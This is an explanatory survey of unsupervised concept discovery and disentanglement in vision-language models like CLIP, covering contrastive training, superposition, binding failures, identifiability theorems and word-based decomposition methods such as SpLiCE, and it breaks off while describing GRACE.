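# Unsupervised Concept Discovery and Disentanglement in Vision-Language Models

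## What is a concept inside a vision-language model?

A vision-language model is a neural network that learns from images and text together. Dual encoders such as CLIP and SigLIP score how well an image and a text match. Text-generating models such as LLaVA and Qwen-VL write about an image. Both kinds first turn the image into embeddings, vectors of several hundred numbers or more, and everything they later do with the image depends on those vectors.

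In this literature and below, a concept is a property, part, object or scene type that a person can recognise and that a method ties to a direction in embedding space. For example, one common version of CLIP turns a photograph of a bald eagle into an embedding, a vector of 512 numbers. This vector is closer to the vector for "a bald eagle" than to the vector for "a tabby cat", so it must contain information about the bird, but no single number represents the white head, the yellow beak or the brown body. Unsupervised concept discovery searches embeddings for such properties without human labels identifying which properties an image has or where they are. Disentanglement separates the properties, so that each has its own unit or its own region of the image and can change without the others.

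### How a dual encoder matches images and text

CLIP set the pattern for dual encoders. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, collected 400 million image-text pairs from the internet and trained two networks side by side, one for images and one for text. Both networks output vectors of the same length, so one can compare an image vector $\mathbf{f}$ with a text vector $\mathbf{g}$ by their cosine similarity:

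$$\cos(\mathbf{f},\mathbf{g})=\frac{\mathbf{f}\cdot\mathbf{g}}{\|\mathbf{f}\|\,\|\mathbf{g}\|}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The vectors' lengths cancel out, so only their directions affect the value.

Training proceeds in batches. A batch of $N$ pairs allows $N^2$ pairings of an image with a text, of which only $N$ are real; CLIP's batches held 32,768 pairs. The contrastive loss is a number that falls as the real pairings become more similar than the wrong ones. Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues (2023), in *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training*, write CLIP's version as

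$$L=-\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\log\frac{e^{t\,\mathbf{x}_i\cdot\mathbf{y}_i}}{\sum_{j}e^{t\,\mathbf{x}_i\cdot\mathbf{y}_j}}+\log\frac{e^{t\,\mathbf{x}_i\cdot\mathbf{y}_i}}{\sum_{j}e^{t\,\mathbf{x}_j\cdot\mathbf{y}_i}}\right)$$

Here $\mathbf{x}_i$ and $\mathbf{y}_i$ are the embeddings of image $i$ and text $i$, scaled to length 1, and $t$ is a learned scale factor. The left-hand logarithm measures how well the model matches image $i$ to its own text among the texts in the batch, and the right-hand one measures how well it matches text $i$ to its own image among the images.

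Suppose a batch pairs the eagle photograph with the caption "a bald eagle" and a photograph of a cat with the caption "a tabby cat". Let both correct pairings have a cosine of 0.3, both wrong ones a cosine of 0.1, and let $t$ be 10. Every fraction in the formula then equals $e^{3}/(e^{3}+e^{1})\approx 0.88$, and the loss is $-\ln 0.88\approx 0.13$. If all four cosines were equal, the loss would be $\ln 2\approx 0.69$. With $t$ fixed, the loss depends only on the four similarities between whole images and whole captions. The formula has no term for a head or a beak, or for where either of them is.

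Zhai and colleagues' SigLIP replaces the choice among all texts in the batch with a separate yes-or-no decision for each image-text pair. This makes training more efficient and works better with small batches, but the model still compares one vector for the whole image with one for the whole text.

### Patch tokens and the image-level embedding

Most current image encoders are vision transformers, which Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) introduced in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*. The network cuts an image of $H\times W$ pixels into squares of $P\times P$ pixels, which gives $N=HW/P^2$ patches. A 224 × 224 image gives 49 patches when $P=32$ and 196 when $P=16$. The network turns each patch into a vector and adds a code for the patch's position. The sequence also includes the class token, a vector that doesn't correspond to any patch. In every layer, self-attention updates each vector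 with a weighted mixture of all the others.

After the last layer, CLIP applies a linear projection to the class token to produce the image-level embedding, $\mathbf{x}_i$ in the loss. The remaining vectors, one for each square of the image, are the patch tokens.

CLIP's training compares only the image-level embedding with text. The final patch tokens take no part in the loss, and they match local content poorly (*Fine-grained CLIP fine-tuning with self-annotated region alignment*, 2026). *TraceCLIP* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) averaged the final patch tokens inside the true box around an object and picked the category name with the most similar text embedding. The answer was right 11.3% of the time for one CLIP model and 8.7% for a larger one. Accuracy rose to 43.1% and 47.1% when they instead read out what each patch contributes to the class token in the last attention layer. So CLIP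 does hold information about what is where, but the final patch tokens are a poor place to look for it. A patch token over the eagle's beak need not represent a beak. Some newer dual encoders do better, and *TIPSv2* (2026) reports a large improvement in how well patch tokens agree with text.

In text-generating models the patch tokens matter more, because the language model receives them directly. For LLaVA, Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Instruction Tuning*, multiplied each patch feature from a CLIP encoder by a learned matrix to produce a vector of the same length as the language model's word vectors. The language model processes these vectors in sequence with the words of the user's question. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a more elaborate connection. A two-layer network merges each block of 2 × 2 patch features into one visual token, and features from three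 depths of the image encoder also go into the first three layers of the language model. Such a model might represent "yellow beak" in many more places, including the layers of the language model.

### Concepts as directions

The idea that meaning lies in directions is older than CLIP. Researchers who studied word embeddings found that the vector for "king", minus "man", plus "woman", lands near "queen", as if one fixed step in the space changed the gender of a word. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, generalised this into what the field now calls the linear representation hypothesis. In the form that concept discovery uses, it says that an embedding is approximately a sparse weighted sum of concept directions:

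$$\mathbf{h}\approx\sum_{i=1}^{c} z_i\,\mathbf{d}_i,\qquad \text{with only a few } z_i\neq 0$$

Each $\mathbf{d}_i$ is a direction of length 1, and $z_i$ measures how strongly the concept is present. For the eagle, the sum might be 0.5 times the direction for "white head", plus 0.4 times "yellow beak", plus 0.4 times "brown body", plus a few other terms for sky and branches. The thousands of remaining directions would have a weight of zero. The set of all directions is the dictionary. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (Mencattini, Nikolaou et al., 2026) states formally that the dictionary has many more directions than the embedding has dimensions, that any two directions are nearly at right angles, and that only a few are active at once. Many methods also require the weights to be non-negative, since a negative amount of "tiger" has no clear meaning.

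In *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)*, Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2024) tested whether CLIP behaves this way. They pasted two images into opposite corners of a blank one, embedded the two originals and the combined image, and looked for the weighted sum of the two single embeddings that came closest to the joint one. The weights were near one half each, as the hypothesis predicts. The cosine similarity between the sum and the joint embedding was about 0.76 for images and 0.88 for text. This is decent agreement, but a cosine of 0.76 means the two parts account for less than 60% of the joint embedding's squared length.

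A harder test is whether a concept keeps the same direction across different kinds of image. *Do vision models know that three is three?* (Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh, 2026) ran this test on 46 image encoders. It paired embeddings of, for example, clean rooms with the most similar embeddings of dirty rooms and measured whether the differences pointed the same way. Within one kind of image, the differences nearly always aligned more than chance could explain. Across kinds, the direction from clean to dirty carried over in 52% of the cases tested, and the direction from dry to wet in only 18%. CLIP-like models were more consistent than models trained on category labels, but even their directions could carry over weakly. In a SigLIP model, the direction for dirtiness estimated from rooms had an average cosine of 0.66 with the clean-to-dirty differences for rooms and 0.13 with those for carpets.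 A direction for "white" estimated from birds' heads may likewise fit white cars poorly.

In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) separate a strong version of the hypothesis, in which every feature a network uses has a linear direction, from a weak version, in which some do. The strong version has counterexamples, at least in language models, which represent the days of the week on a circle. The weak version is nearly unfalsifiable, because success with one concept in one model implies nothing about other concepts or models. Lee and colleagues conclude that a claim of linearity is well defined only for a stated model, layer, concept and dataset. They also find that a large share of the papers that invoke the hypothesis assume it to justify their tools and do not test it. Most work on concept discovery does the same.

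### Superposition and polysemantic units

A 512-dimensional space can have at most 512 directions at right angles to each other, but people can recognise far more than 512 visual properties. In superposition, a model stores more concepts than the space has dimensions by using directions that are only nearly at right angles.

Elhage and colleagues demonstrated superposition in a tiny network that had to store five features in two dimensions. When all the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, in two opposed pairs. At 90%, it stored all five as a pentagon. Features stored this way interfere with each other. Neighbouring directions in a pentagon have a cosine of about 0.31, so a fully active feature makes each neighbour look about 31% active. Rare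 features are seldom active together, and the network can filter out the small false signals. In larger spaces, the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) finds that the number of stored features can still grow exponentially even if the network must read each one back out by a linear operation.

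Superposition is one reason why single units are hard to interpret. A unit is polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated concepts, and monosemantic if it responds to one. *Do VLMs Have Bad Eyes?* (2025) describes a neuron in a CLIP model that is highly active on both circles and squares but only weakly active on triangles, and takes this as evidence of superposition. This activity alone doesn't establish superposition, because polysemantic units can arise without it, as *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) explains. Suppose a two-dimensional space represents just two concepts, with "white head" along $(0.7, 0.7)$ and "yellow beak" along $(0.7, -0.7)$. The directions are at right angles, so the concepts don't interfere, but the first coordinate rises with either one because the concept directions don't line up with the coordinate axes.

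In both situations, the solution is to look for the directions instead of reading individual coordinates. For example, a sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns a large dictionary of features by rebuilding each embedding from a few of them.

### Two meanings of "entangled"

Papers on this subject use "entangled" in two senses. In the first, two concepts share a direction or a unit in the embedding space, or their directions overlap. Zhou and Gerych (2026), in *ConceptBasis*, describe how this happens when researchers estimate a concept's direction by subtracting the average embedding of images without the concept from the average of those with it. If most of the yellow beaks in a collection belong to bald eagles, the "yellow beak" direction will contain a good deal of "white head". Correcting for this co-occurrence helps, but they note that the corrected directions can still overlap.

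In the other sense, concepts are entangled when their heat maps cover the same region of an image although the concepts lie in different places. A heat map shows how strongly each region is tied to a concept. The simplest way to make one is to compute the cosine between the concept's direction and every patch token; other methods trace the image-text score back through the network to the patches that produced it. *DEAL* (Li, Ma and Peng, 2024), which trains CLIP to keep such maps apart, reports that CLIP's maps for visibly different parts of a bald eagle, such as "white head", "yellow beak" and "dark brown body", looked much alike. Overlap alone is not a fault, since the maps for "head" and "beak" should overlap.

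The two senses are related but not equivalent. If two concepts have exactly the same direction, any heat map computed from that direction is the same for both. But concepts with different directions can still have overlapping maps. Self-attention mixes information among patches, so the directions for "white head" and "brown body" can both show up in the same patch tokens. A method can therefore separate the directions without making the maps any less blurred.

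To score a heat map against the true region, researchers usually apply a threshold, so that each patch or pixel counts as in or out, and compute the intersection over union (IoU):

$$\text{IoU}=\frac{\text{area in both regions}}{\text{area in at least one of them}}$$

Suppose the eagle's beak fills 2 of the 49 patches and the thresholded map for "yellow beak" covers 10, including those 2. The IoU is 2/10, or 0.2. The map covers the whole beak but scores low because it also covers most of the bird. The mIoU is the mean IoU over many images or concepts.

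### How much supervision is left in "unsupervised"

None of the methods in this field needs a person to label concepts such as white heads in photographs, but they differ in how much they rely on language. Radford and colleagues complained in 2021 that papers used the terms unsupervised, self-supervised, weakly supervised and supervised for methods with much the same training signal, and the terminology is not much more consistent now.

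Some methods use a language model to write the concept phrases. Li and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 the category name "bald eagle" and asked for distinguishing visual features. A plain request produced items such as "wingspan 2.5 meters", which can't be seen in a photograph. A more careful prompt with worked examples produced "white head and tail" and "dark brown body". This approach requires the category name in advance, and it tests for features the language model associates with eagles, whether or not CLIP represents eagles that way.

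A method that uses a fixed word list needs neither a category name nor a language model. Bhalla and colleagues took the 10,000 most common single words and 5,000 most common two-word phrases from a large collection of image captions, after filtering out near-duplicates, and used the same list for every image. A concept missing from the list cannot appear in the result, so "white head" can be a separate concept only if enough captions contain the phrase.

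Sparse autoencoders can learn features without any language until the features have to be named. Mencattini and colleagues trained theirs on patch tokens from DINOv2, an encoder that learns from images alone, so words played no part in forming the dictionary. One of its features might be active only on the eagle's beak, but it is labeled only with a number, and a person or an automated method still has to work out what it stands for. A sparse autoencoder trained on CLIP is only partly independent of language, because 400 million captions shaped CLIP's embeddings before the search for concepts began.

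## Why are fine-grained concepts entangled?

Captions often specify which colour belongs to which object, but CLIP's training does little to make the model represent these pairings. Some concepts also rarely appear apart in the data, which makes them hard to separate. Even with unlimited data, a method can't determine the concepts without making assumptions about them.

### Little reward for binding

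Binding means representing which properties belong to which object. A model that binds can distinguish a white head and yellow beak from a yellow head and white beak. Researchers say a model behaves like a bag of words if it represents all four concepts but not how they pair up.

*When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words* (Yuksekgonul, Bianchi et al., 2022) tested this with ARO, a benchmark of more than 50,000 cases. Its attribute test shows a model a photograph and two captions that differ only in which adjective goes with which noun. For example, one might mention a crouched cat beside an open door, and the other an open cat beside a crouched door. CLIP scored the correct caption higher in 62% of cases, where guessing would give 50%. Two other models of the time, BLIP and X-VLM, reached 88% and 87%, so the test wasn't too hard.

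Standard tests did not reveal this weakness. Most models still matched images to captions almost as well when the researchers shuffled the words of every caption, or cut every image into nine pieces and rearranged them. CLIP is trained on the same matching task, so a model can reach a low loss while ignoring word order and layout. The researchers then fine-tuned CLIP with wrong answers that included captions whose words had been swapped. Its score rose from 62% to 71% on attributes, and from 63% to 81% on relations such as "the dog is behind the tree".

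Lo (2026), in *The Limits of Binding in Dual Encoders*, calculated how small the incentive to bind is, using a simplified loss with one wrong caption per image:

$$L_{\text{blind}}-L\;\le\;(\pi+\pi_{\text{impl}})\log 2+\text{remainder}$$

$L$ is the loss of any model, and $L_{\text{blind}}$ is its loss after averaging its scores over all captions that contain the same object and attribute words, which removes any ability to bind. $\pi$ is the share of wrong captions that deliberately swap the attributes, and $\pi_{\text{impl}}$ is the chance that a randomly drawn wrong caption contains the same words as the right one. The remainder shrinks exponentially as captions with different words become easier to tell apart. If $\pi + \pi_{\text{impl}}$ is one in 100,000, the first term is about 0.000007. For comparison, a model that can't tell any captions apart has a loss of 0.69. A model of unlimited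 capacity would still bind at the exact optimum, but training guarantees this only if it brings the loss within this small margin of the optimum.

The format, a single vector for each image and each text, may also be a cause. *Is CLIP ideal?* (2025) argues that if images of the same object with different attributes must stay close together, then under some further conditions the two pairings get identical embeddings. Lo reformulated the requirements for a competent dual encoder and showed that vectors satisfying them exist in as few as four dimensions for a scene with two attribute-object pairs. CLIP's 512 dimensions are therefore not the bottleneck in principle.

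### Binding within each modality

A model can fail the caption test because its embeddings don't encode which attribute belongs to which object, or because the image and text embeddings encode this differently. Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025), in *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, separated the two explanations using synthetic scenes of two objects. On three collections of these scenes, CLIP picked the correct caption over the swapped one 50% to 56% of the time. They then trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict the attribute of a particular object, such as the colour of the cube, from a frozen embedding. On pairings absent from their training data, the probes were right 95% to 99% of the time given only the image embedding, and 99% to 100% of the time given only the text embedding. Guessing the attribute would be right 12%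 or 25% of the time, depending on the collection.

These scores overstate the binding somewhat. Knowing only which two colours are in the scene allows a correct guess half the time. Probes on encoders deliberately trained as bags of words reached 66% for images and 85% for text, though CLIP's embeddings still did clearly better.

If the image and text embeddings both contain the pairing, a simple correction might align them. The researchers left CLIP unchanged and multiplied its text embeddings by one matrix, trained with swapped captions. Accuracy on the synthetic scenes rose to between 94% and 97%. Photographs showed smaller gains, from 63% to 69% on ARO's attribute test and from 62% to 74% on the word-swapping part of another benchmark, SugarCrepe. Misalignment thus explains nearly all of the failure for two simple objects, but perhaps much less of it for real scenes.

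The same group looked for the cause of the misalignment in *How can embedding models bind concepts?* (Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh, 2026). They found that CLIP's embedding of a two-object scene is close to the sum of one vector per object, and that each object's vector contains more than the sum of its concept vectors. When they subtracted the concept vectors from image embeddings, the accuracy of probes for concepts fell from 94% to 5%, while the accuracy of probes for whole objects fell only from 96% to 85%.

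To test whether this extra part follows a rule, they trained small networks to predict a scene's embedding from a list of its concepts, then tested them on objects that combined those concepts in new ways. The predicted embeddings usually contained the right concepts, but for CLIP's image encoder they identified the right objects less than 20% of the time. CLIP seems to store each combination more or less separately, leaving its image and text encoders without a shared rule for combining concepts. If this also holds for parts of a bird, adding the directions for "yellow" and "beak" won't give the direction for "yellow beak", and a dictionary would need a separate entry for it.

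Matching colours to shapes is harder in crowded scenes. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, placed 18 coloured shapes in each image and measured how much of the uncertainty about which combinations were present a probe could resolve. From DINOv2's class token, the best probe recovered 48.5% of this information and a linear probe only 14.3%. From the full set of patch tokens, a probe recovered 92.2%. DINOv2 was trained without captions, so pairings are lost not only through caption matching but also when an image is compressed into one vector. On a related measure with a slightly different set of shapes, CLIP scored 47.7% and DINOv2 41.8%, and a higher image resolution raised CLIP's score to 56.4%. A successful probe shows only that the information is there, and the model may not use it.

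### Concepts that always appear together

Suppose that in some collection of photographs a white head and a yellow beak are always present together and equally strong. With strength $z$ and directions $\mathbf{d}_1$ and $\mathbf{d}_2$, they contribute

$$z\,\mathbf{d}_1+z\,\mathbf{d}_2=z\,(\mathbf{d}_1+\mathbf{v})+z\,(\mathbf{d}_2-\mathbf{v})$$

to the embedding, for any vector $\mathbf{v}$ whatever. The data fix only the sum of the two directions. As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) puts it in general terms, no unsupervised method that works by rebuilding embeddings can reliably separate such features without further assumptions.

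A preference for few active features makes this worse, because a single direction for "white head and yellow beak" rebuilds the embeddings just as well with half as many active features. A few photographs with only one of the properties may not be enough to separate them. With 1,000 photographs of both properties and 10 of only the beak, perhaps of blackbirds, separate features for head and beak would be active 2,010 times in total. A merged feature plus one for the beak alone would rebuild every embedding equally well but be active only 1,010 times, so the preference for few active features would still favor the entangled solution.

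Bhalla and colleagues found that "woman" and "swimwear" often appear together in CIFAR100, a standard set of small labelled images, because many of its pictures of women show them in swimwear. Co-occurrence also seems to affect how well CLIP recognises objects. In *Adapting Vision-Language Models from Iconic to Inclusive for Multi-Label Recognition Without Labels* (2026), the ten categories that CLIP recognised worst were inconspicuous objects or ones that usually accompany others, while the ten it recognised best were prominent or largely unrelated to other categories. This is only a correlation, and small objects would be hard to recognise anyway.

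*How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?* (2026) describes concept association bias, a more specific error in which a model relies on the typical pairings in its training data. With size words such as "big" and "small", a large CLIP-type model was right 82% of the time for a single object but only 33.8% of the time when a second object was present. In the remaining two-object cases, it attached the word to the wrong object.

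Uselis and colleagues tested the role of the data directly by training small dual encoders from scratch on synthetic scenes and varying how many of the possible objects appeared in training. In the largest setting, with 125,000 possible objects, raising the share from 30% to 40% improved recognition of unseen objects from below chance to nearly perfect. Training on varied combinations can therefore produce binding even in a dual encoder. But the text side of these models received clean descriptions of single objects or concepts, a much clearer signal than web captions.

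### The impossibility theorem

Better data and a better objective would still leave a theoretical obstacle. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that unsupervised disentanglement is impossible without assumptions about both the model and the data. They showed that for any two or more independent factors $\mathbf{z}$ with a probability density, there are infinitely many invertible functions $f$ for which $f(\mathbf{z})$ has the same distribution as $\mathbf{z}$, but every coordinate of $f(\mathbf{z})$ depends on every coordinate of $\mathbf{z}$.

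Two Gaussian factors make this concrete. Let $z_1$ be the whiteness of a bird's head and $z_2$ the yellowness of its beak, both measured in standard deviations from the average. If they are independent and normally distributed, their joint density is

$$p(z_1,z_2)=\frac{1}{2\pi}\,e^{-(z_1^2+z_2^2)/2}$$

Now rotate the axes by 45 degrees:

$$u_1=\frac{z_1+z_2}{\sqrt2},\qquad u_2=\frac{z_2-z_1}{\sqrt2}$$

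Since $u_1^2+u_2^2=z_1^2+z_2^2$, the density keeps the same form, and $u_1$ and $u_2$ are also independent and normally distributed. But each of them mixes head and beak. For any process that turns $z_1$ and $z_2'$ into images, another can start from $u_1$ and $u_2$, rotate them back and produce the same images equally often. The images alone therefore can't be used to determine which pair is the real one. *DSReg* (2026) states more generally that no criterion that depends only on the distribution can detect a rotation of Gaussian factors.

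Rotating sparse factors changes their joint distribution. Suppose each of two independent properties is absent from 90% of images and varies in strength in the rest. Then 81% of images have neither property, 18% have exactly one and 1% have both. On a plot of $z_1$ against $z_2$, the images with one property lie along the axes and form a cross. A 45-degree rotation moves the cross onto the diagonals. An image at $(1, 0)$ has one active factor, but the rotation moves it to about $(0.71, -0.71)$, where it has two. The average number of active factors per image rises from 0.2 to 0.38, so a method that looks for few active factors will select the original axes. Factors can also lack rotational symmetry without being exactly zero in most images. The Laplace distribution, for example, has a sharper peak at zero and heavier tails than a Gaussian, and the contours for two independent factors are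 diamonds instead of circles.

Sparsity helps only if the embedding is a linear function of the concepts, or close to one. Locatello and colleagues note that their theorem also covers distributions that a rotation would change, because $f$ need not be linear. With two Laplace factors, for example, one can stretch each until it is Gaussian, rotate the pair and then undo the stretching. The result has the original distribution, but each coordinate mixes both factors. The linear representation hypothesis provides the assumption of linearity, so Sonthalia and colleagues' finding that concept directions shift between kinds of image weakens both the hypothesis and the guarantee that depends on it.

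The theorem doesn't rule out success in practice, since real images may have structure that a method can exploit. Locatello and colleagues tested this by training more than 12,000 models with six methods on seven datasets of simple images. The random seed and the settings affected the results more than the choice of method did, and they found no reliable way to identify the good models without labels. All the models were variational autoencoders, networks that compress images and rebuild them, so the quantitative results may not apply to CLIP. Choosing among several results without labels is a problem for newer methods too.

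### What newer theorems guarantee

More recent work studies when features are identifiable, meaning that the data determine them up to harmless changes such as reordering. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proves that a sparse autoencoder can recover the true features in the limit where they are so rare that two are almost never active at once. A photograph of an eagle is far from this limit because its head, beak and body appear together. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) allows several active features per input and more features than dimensions, but it needs further conditions on how the features occur.

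Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, set a more modest goal: two training runs should end with nearly the same directions and activations, whether or not these match the true concepts. They first proved that agreement on the dictionary isn't enough. For some dictionaries, two encoders can rebuild the embeddings equally well with different features active. To exclude this, they require

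$$\left|\frac{\|D\mathbf{z}\|^2}{\|\mathbf{z}\|^2}-1\right|\le\delta$$

The columns of $D$ are the feature directions, and $\delta$ should be small. The condition must hold for any weights $\mathbf{z}$ on the features active in either of two typical inputs. Suppose the directions for "white head" and "white tail" have a cosine of 0.95. With weights of 1 and −1, $\|\mathbf{z}\|^2$ is 2 but $\|D\mathbf{z}\|^2$ is only 0.1, so $\delta$ must be at least 0.95. Swapping one feature for the other therefore hardly changes the rebuilt embedding. The theory also assumes that no two features always occur together. Both conditions are probably hard to meet for fine-grained concepts, since parts of the same animal look alike and appear together.

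*Understanding Hardness of Vision-Language Compositionality from A Token-level Causal Lens* (Chen, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) shows that, with unlimited data and a smooth, invertible process behind the images and texts, the best contrastively trained encoders recover everything that an image and its caption share. They recover it only as a block, so a single concept need not have its own coordinate or direction. The paper also shows that some text encoders align equally well with the images while giving the same embedding to a caption and its word-swapped version. This fits Lo's bound, in which the reward for binding nearly disappears when no wrong caption reuses the words of the right one. *SmartCLIP* (2025) gives conditions for recovering the underlying variables when captions describe only part of an image, and a training method that uses adaptive masks.

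### What each family of methods assumes

Every method for finding concepts has to make assumptions that go beyond the data. Bhalla and colleagues explicitly assume that each image contains few concepts, that CLIP ignores everything else about the image, that its embeddings are linear in the concepts, and that image and text embeddings agree, though they don't claim that these assumptions hold exactly. *A General Concept-based Decomposition for Vision-Language Embeddings* (Peirone, Pistilli and colleagues, 2026) compares an image with every entry in a word list and favours solutions with few concepts. It relies explicitly on CLIP's bag-of-words behaviour, which is enough to detect "yellow" and "beak" but not to decide whether the beak is the yellow part.

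| Family of methods | What it relies on | Where fine-grained concepts cause trouble |
|---|---|---|
| Word lists (Bhalla and colleagues; Peirone and colleagues) | Sparsity, and agreement between images and text | Separate words don't say which property belongs to which part |
| Sparse autoencoders (Nelson and colleagues) | Sparsity, linearity and varied combinations | Similar parts appear together |
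| Further training on captions (Yuksekgonul and colleagues; *SmartCLIP*) | Images paired with informative text | Ordinary wrong captions rarely test the pairing |
| Training heat maps apart (DEAL) | Different concepts lie in different places | A colour and the part that has it share a place |

Spatial structure can help separate concepts that sparsity can't. A head and a beak that appear together in every photograph still occupy different patches, and Huang and colleagues' results for DINOv2 suggest that patch tokens keep most of the pairings that a single vector loses. But location can't separate "yellow" from "beak", because both are in the same patches. Separating them requires images of beaks in other colours.

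## Can an image be broken down into words from a fixed vocabulary?

Since images alone can't determine the concepts, one solution is to use a fixed dictionary of words. A dual encoder makes this easy, because its text encoder can supply a vector for any word. If the embedding of an eagle photograph is close to a weighted sum of the vectors for "eagle", "beak" and "sky", the weights describe the photograph. Rocchi, Fel and Franchi (2025) point out in *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* that methods with fixed directions and methods that learn them, such as sparse autoencoders, both rebuild embeddings from non-negative combinations of directions, but differ in how they choose those directions.

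### The modality gap

Image and text vectors occupy different regions of their shared space, an offset called the modality gap. Bhalla and colleagues measured it on MSCOCO, a collection of captioned photographs. The average cosine similarity was around 0.3 between two random images and between two random captions, but about zero between a random image and a random caption.

For vectors of length 1, the average cosine between random pairs equals the squared length of the mean vector. The mean image vector and the mean caption vector therefore each have a length of about $\sqrt{0.3}\approx 0.55$. The two means are nearly at right angles. A typical text vector is the sum of a part that all texts share, with a length of about 0.55, and a distinctive part with a length of about 0.84.

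The shared part can never cancel out in a sum with non-negative weights. Suppose we add ten words with equal weights, and their distinctive parts are at right angles to each other. The shared parts add up to a length of 5.5, but the distinctive parts only to $0.84\sqrt{10}\approx 2.6$. An image embedding at right angles to the shared text direction can then have a cosine of at most 0.44 with the sum, however well the words describe the image.

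Bhalla and colleagues reduce the problem by subtracting the mean image vector from each image vector and the mean vocabulary vector from each word vector, then rescaling the results to length 1. On MSCOCO, this centring brought the average cosine similarity to zero among images, among texts and between images and texts. To check what they had removed, they broke the mean image vector down into words and got "flickr", "posed", "pics", "angle view" and "last post". These terms suggest that centring mainly removes the information that something is a photograph. But centring aligns only the averages, so an image and its caption can still have quite different vectors.

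### Sparse regression on words

Bhalla and colleagues' method, SpLiCE, uses the 15,000 common words and two-word phrases already described. Let $\mathbf{z}$ be the centred image embedding and $C$ the matrix whose columns are the centred word vectors. Ideally, one would find the smallest set of words whose weighted sum has a cosine with $\mathbf{z}$ above some threshold. That search is impractical with so many words, so SpLiCE solves an easier problem:

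$$\min_{\mathbf{w}\ge 0}\;\|C\mathbf{w}-\mathbf{z}\|_2^2+2\lambda\sum_j w_j$$

The first term measures the error in the rebuilt embedding, and the second penalises the total weight, which pushes most weights to exactly zero. A larger $\lambda$ leaves fewer words with nonzero weight. Adding the mean image vector back to $C\mathbf{w}$ and rescaling gives a vector that can replace the original embedding.

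A two-dimensional example shows how the penalty affects the choice between overlapping words. Let "bird" be $(1, 0)$, "white" $(0, 1)$ and "eagle" $(0.8, 0.6)$, and let the image be $\mathbf{z}=(0.6, 0.8)$. The image has a cosine of 0.6 with "bird", 0.8 with "white" and 0.96 with "eagle". Many combinations reproduce the image exactly, including 0.6 "bird" plus 0.8 "white", with a total weight of 1.4, and 0.75 "eagle" plus 0.35 "white", with a total weight of 1.1. The penalty favours the second pair because its total weight is lower.

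With $\lambda=0.2$, the solution is 0.625 "eagle", 0.225 "white" and no "bird". At the minimum, every word in use must have a dot product of exactly $\lambda$ with the error, and every unused word must have a dot product of at most $\lambda$. The rebuilt vector is $(0.5, 0.6)$ and the error is $(0.1, 0.2)$. The error's dot product is 0.2 with both "eagle" and "white", and 0.1 with "bird", so the conditions hold. The rebuilt vector is too short but points in nearly the right direction, with a cosine of 0.999. Once $\lambda$ exceeds 0.56, the weight of "white" is also zero.

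The weight for "bird" is zero although the image shows a bird, because "eagle" already accounts for it. A missing word therefore doesn't mean that the concept is absent. The same effect may explain why Bhalla and colleagues found that nouns dominate the descriptions, while adjectives and verbs appear less often and with smaller weights. They suggest that a noun can cover its usual properties, as "lemon" covers "yellow" and "fruit". This is a drawback for fine-grained concepts, since a description that includes "eagle" can leave out the white head and the yellow beak.

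Requiring non-negative weights prevents the method from using "not night" to express "day". CLIP doesn't represent antonyms as opposite directions anyway. Across 71 pairs of antonyms, the average cosine was 0.72 before centring and 0.14 after it, whereas vectors pointing in opposite directions would have a cosine of −1.

### What SpLiCE keeps and loses

SpLiCE relies on embeddings being roughly additive. The test with two images pasted together only partly supports this. In the text version, the first of two joined captions received a weight of 0.59 and the second 0.47, so their order affects the sum.

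In most of their experiments, Bhalla and colleagues used 5 to 20 words per image. To measure how this affected accuracy, they rebuilt each image's embedding from its words and matched it to the most similar category name, without training a classifier. With 20 to 35 words, accuracy fell from 90% to 86% on Caltech101, a set of everyday objects, from 67% to 66% on the scenes of SUN397, and from 92% to 83% on VOC2007. With 512 words, accuracy matched CLIP's on three other datasets, but a description that long is impractical to read.

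The loss is larger on ImageNet, whose 1,000 categories include many animal breeds and species. Peirone and colleagues measured 62% accuracy for the original CLIP embeddings and 43% for SpLiCE's. This is partly because one or two common words can't express "red-breasted merganser" or "American Staffordshire terrier". When Bhalla and colleagues added the category names to the vocabulary, accuracy rose significantly.

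The rebuilt vectors are much further from the originals than these accuracies suggest. Their cosine similarity to the original embeddings was often no higher than that of vectors rebuilt from random directions. Bhalla and colleagues attribute this to information in CLIP unrelated to meaning, such as camera orientation and lighting. They may be right, but their classification test compares images only with text vectors, so it can't detect the loss of visual details that CLIP stores in directions no text uses.

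Editing the weights gives some evidence that the words separate concepts. On photographs of celebrities, setting the weights for "glasses" and "eyewear" to zero reduced the accuracy of detecting glasses from 88% to 69%, while the accuracy of classifying gender fell only from 97% to 96%. Some information about glasses evidently remained in the weights for other words.

### Preserving similarities instead of embeddings

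SpLiCE solves a separate problem for each image to reproduce its vector as exactly as possible. GRACE, a method by Peirone and colleagues, learns one procedure for all images, mainly to preserve the similarities between them when it translates them into words.

It starts with the cosine $\alpha_{ij}$ between image $i$ and each word $j$. Synonyms would all score highly, so a small network looks at the image embedding and multiplies each cosine by a number between 0 and 1. A softmax, which exponentiates the results and divides them by their sum, then turns them into weights $\mathbf{w}_i$ that add up to 1. The rebuilt embedding is

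$$\tilde{\mathbf{z}}_i=\mathbf{w}_i^{\top}C\,Q$$

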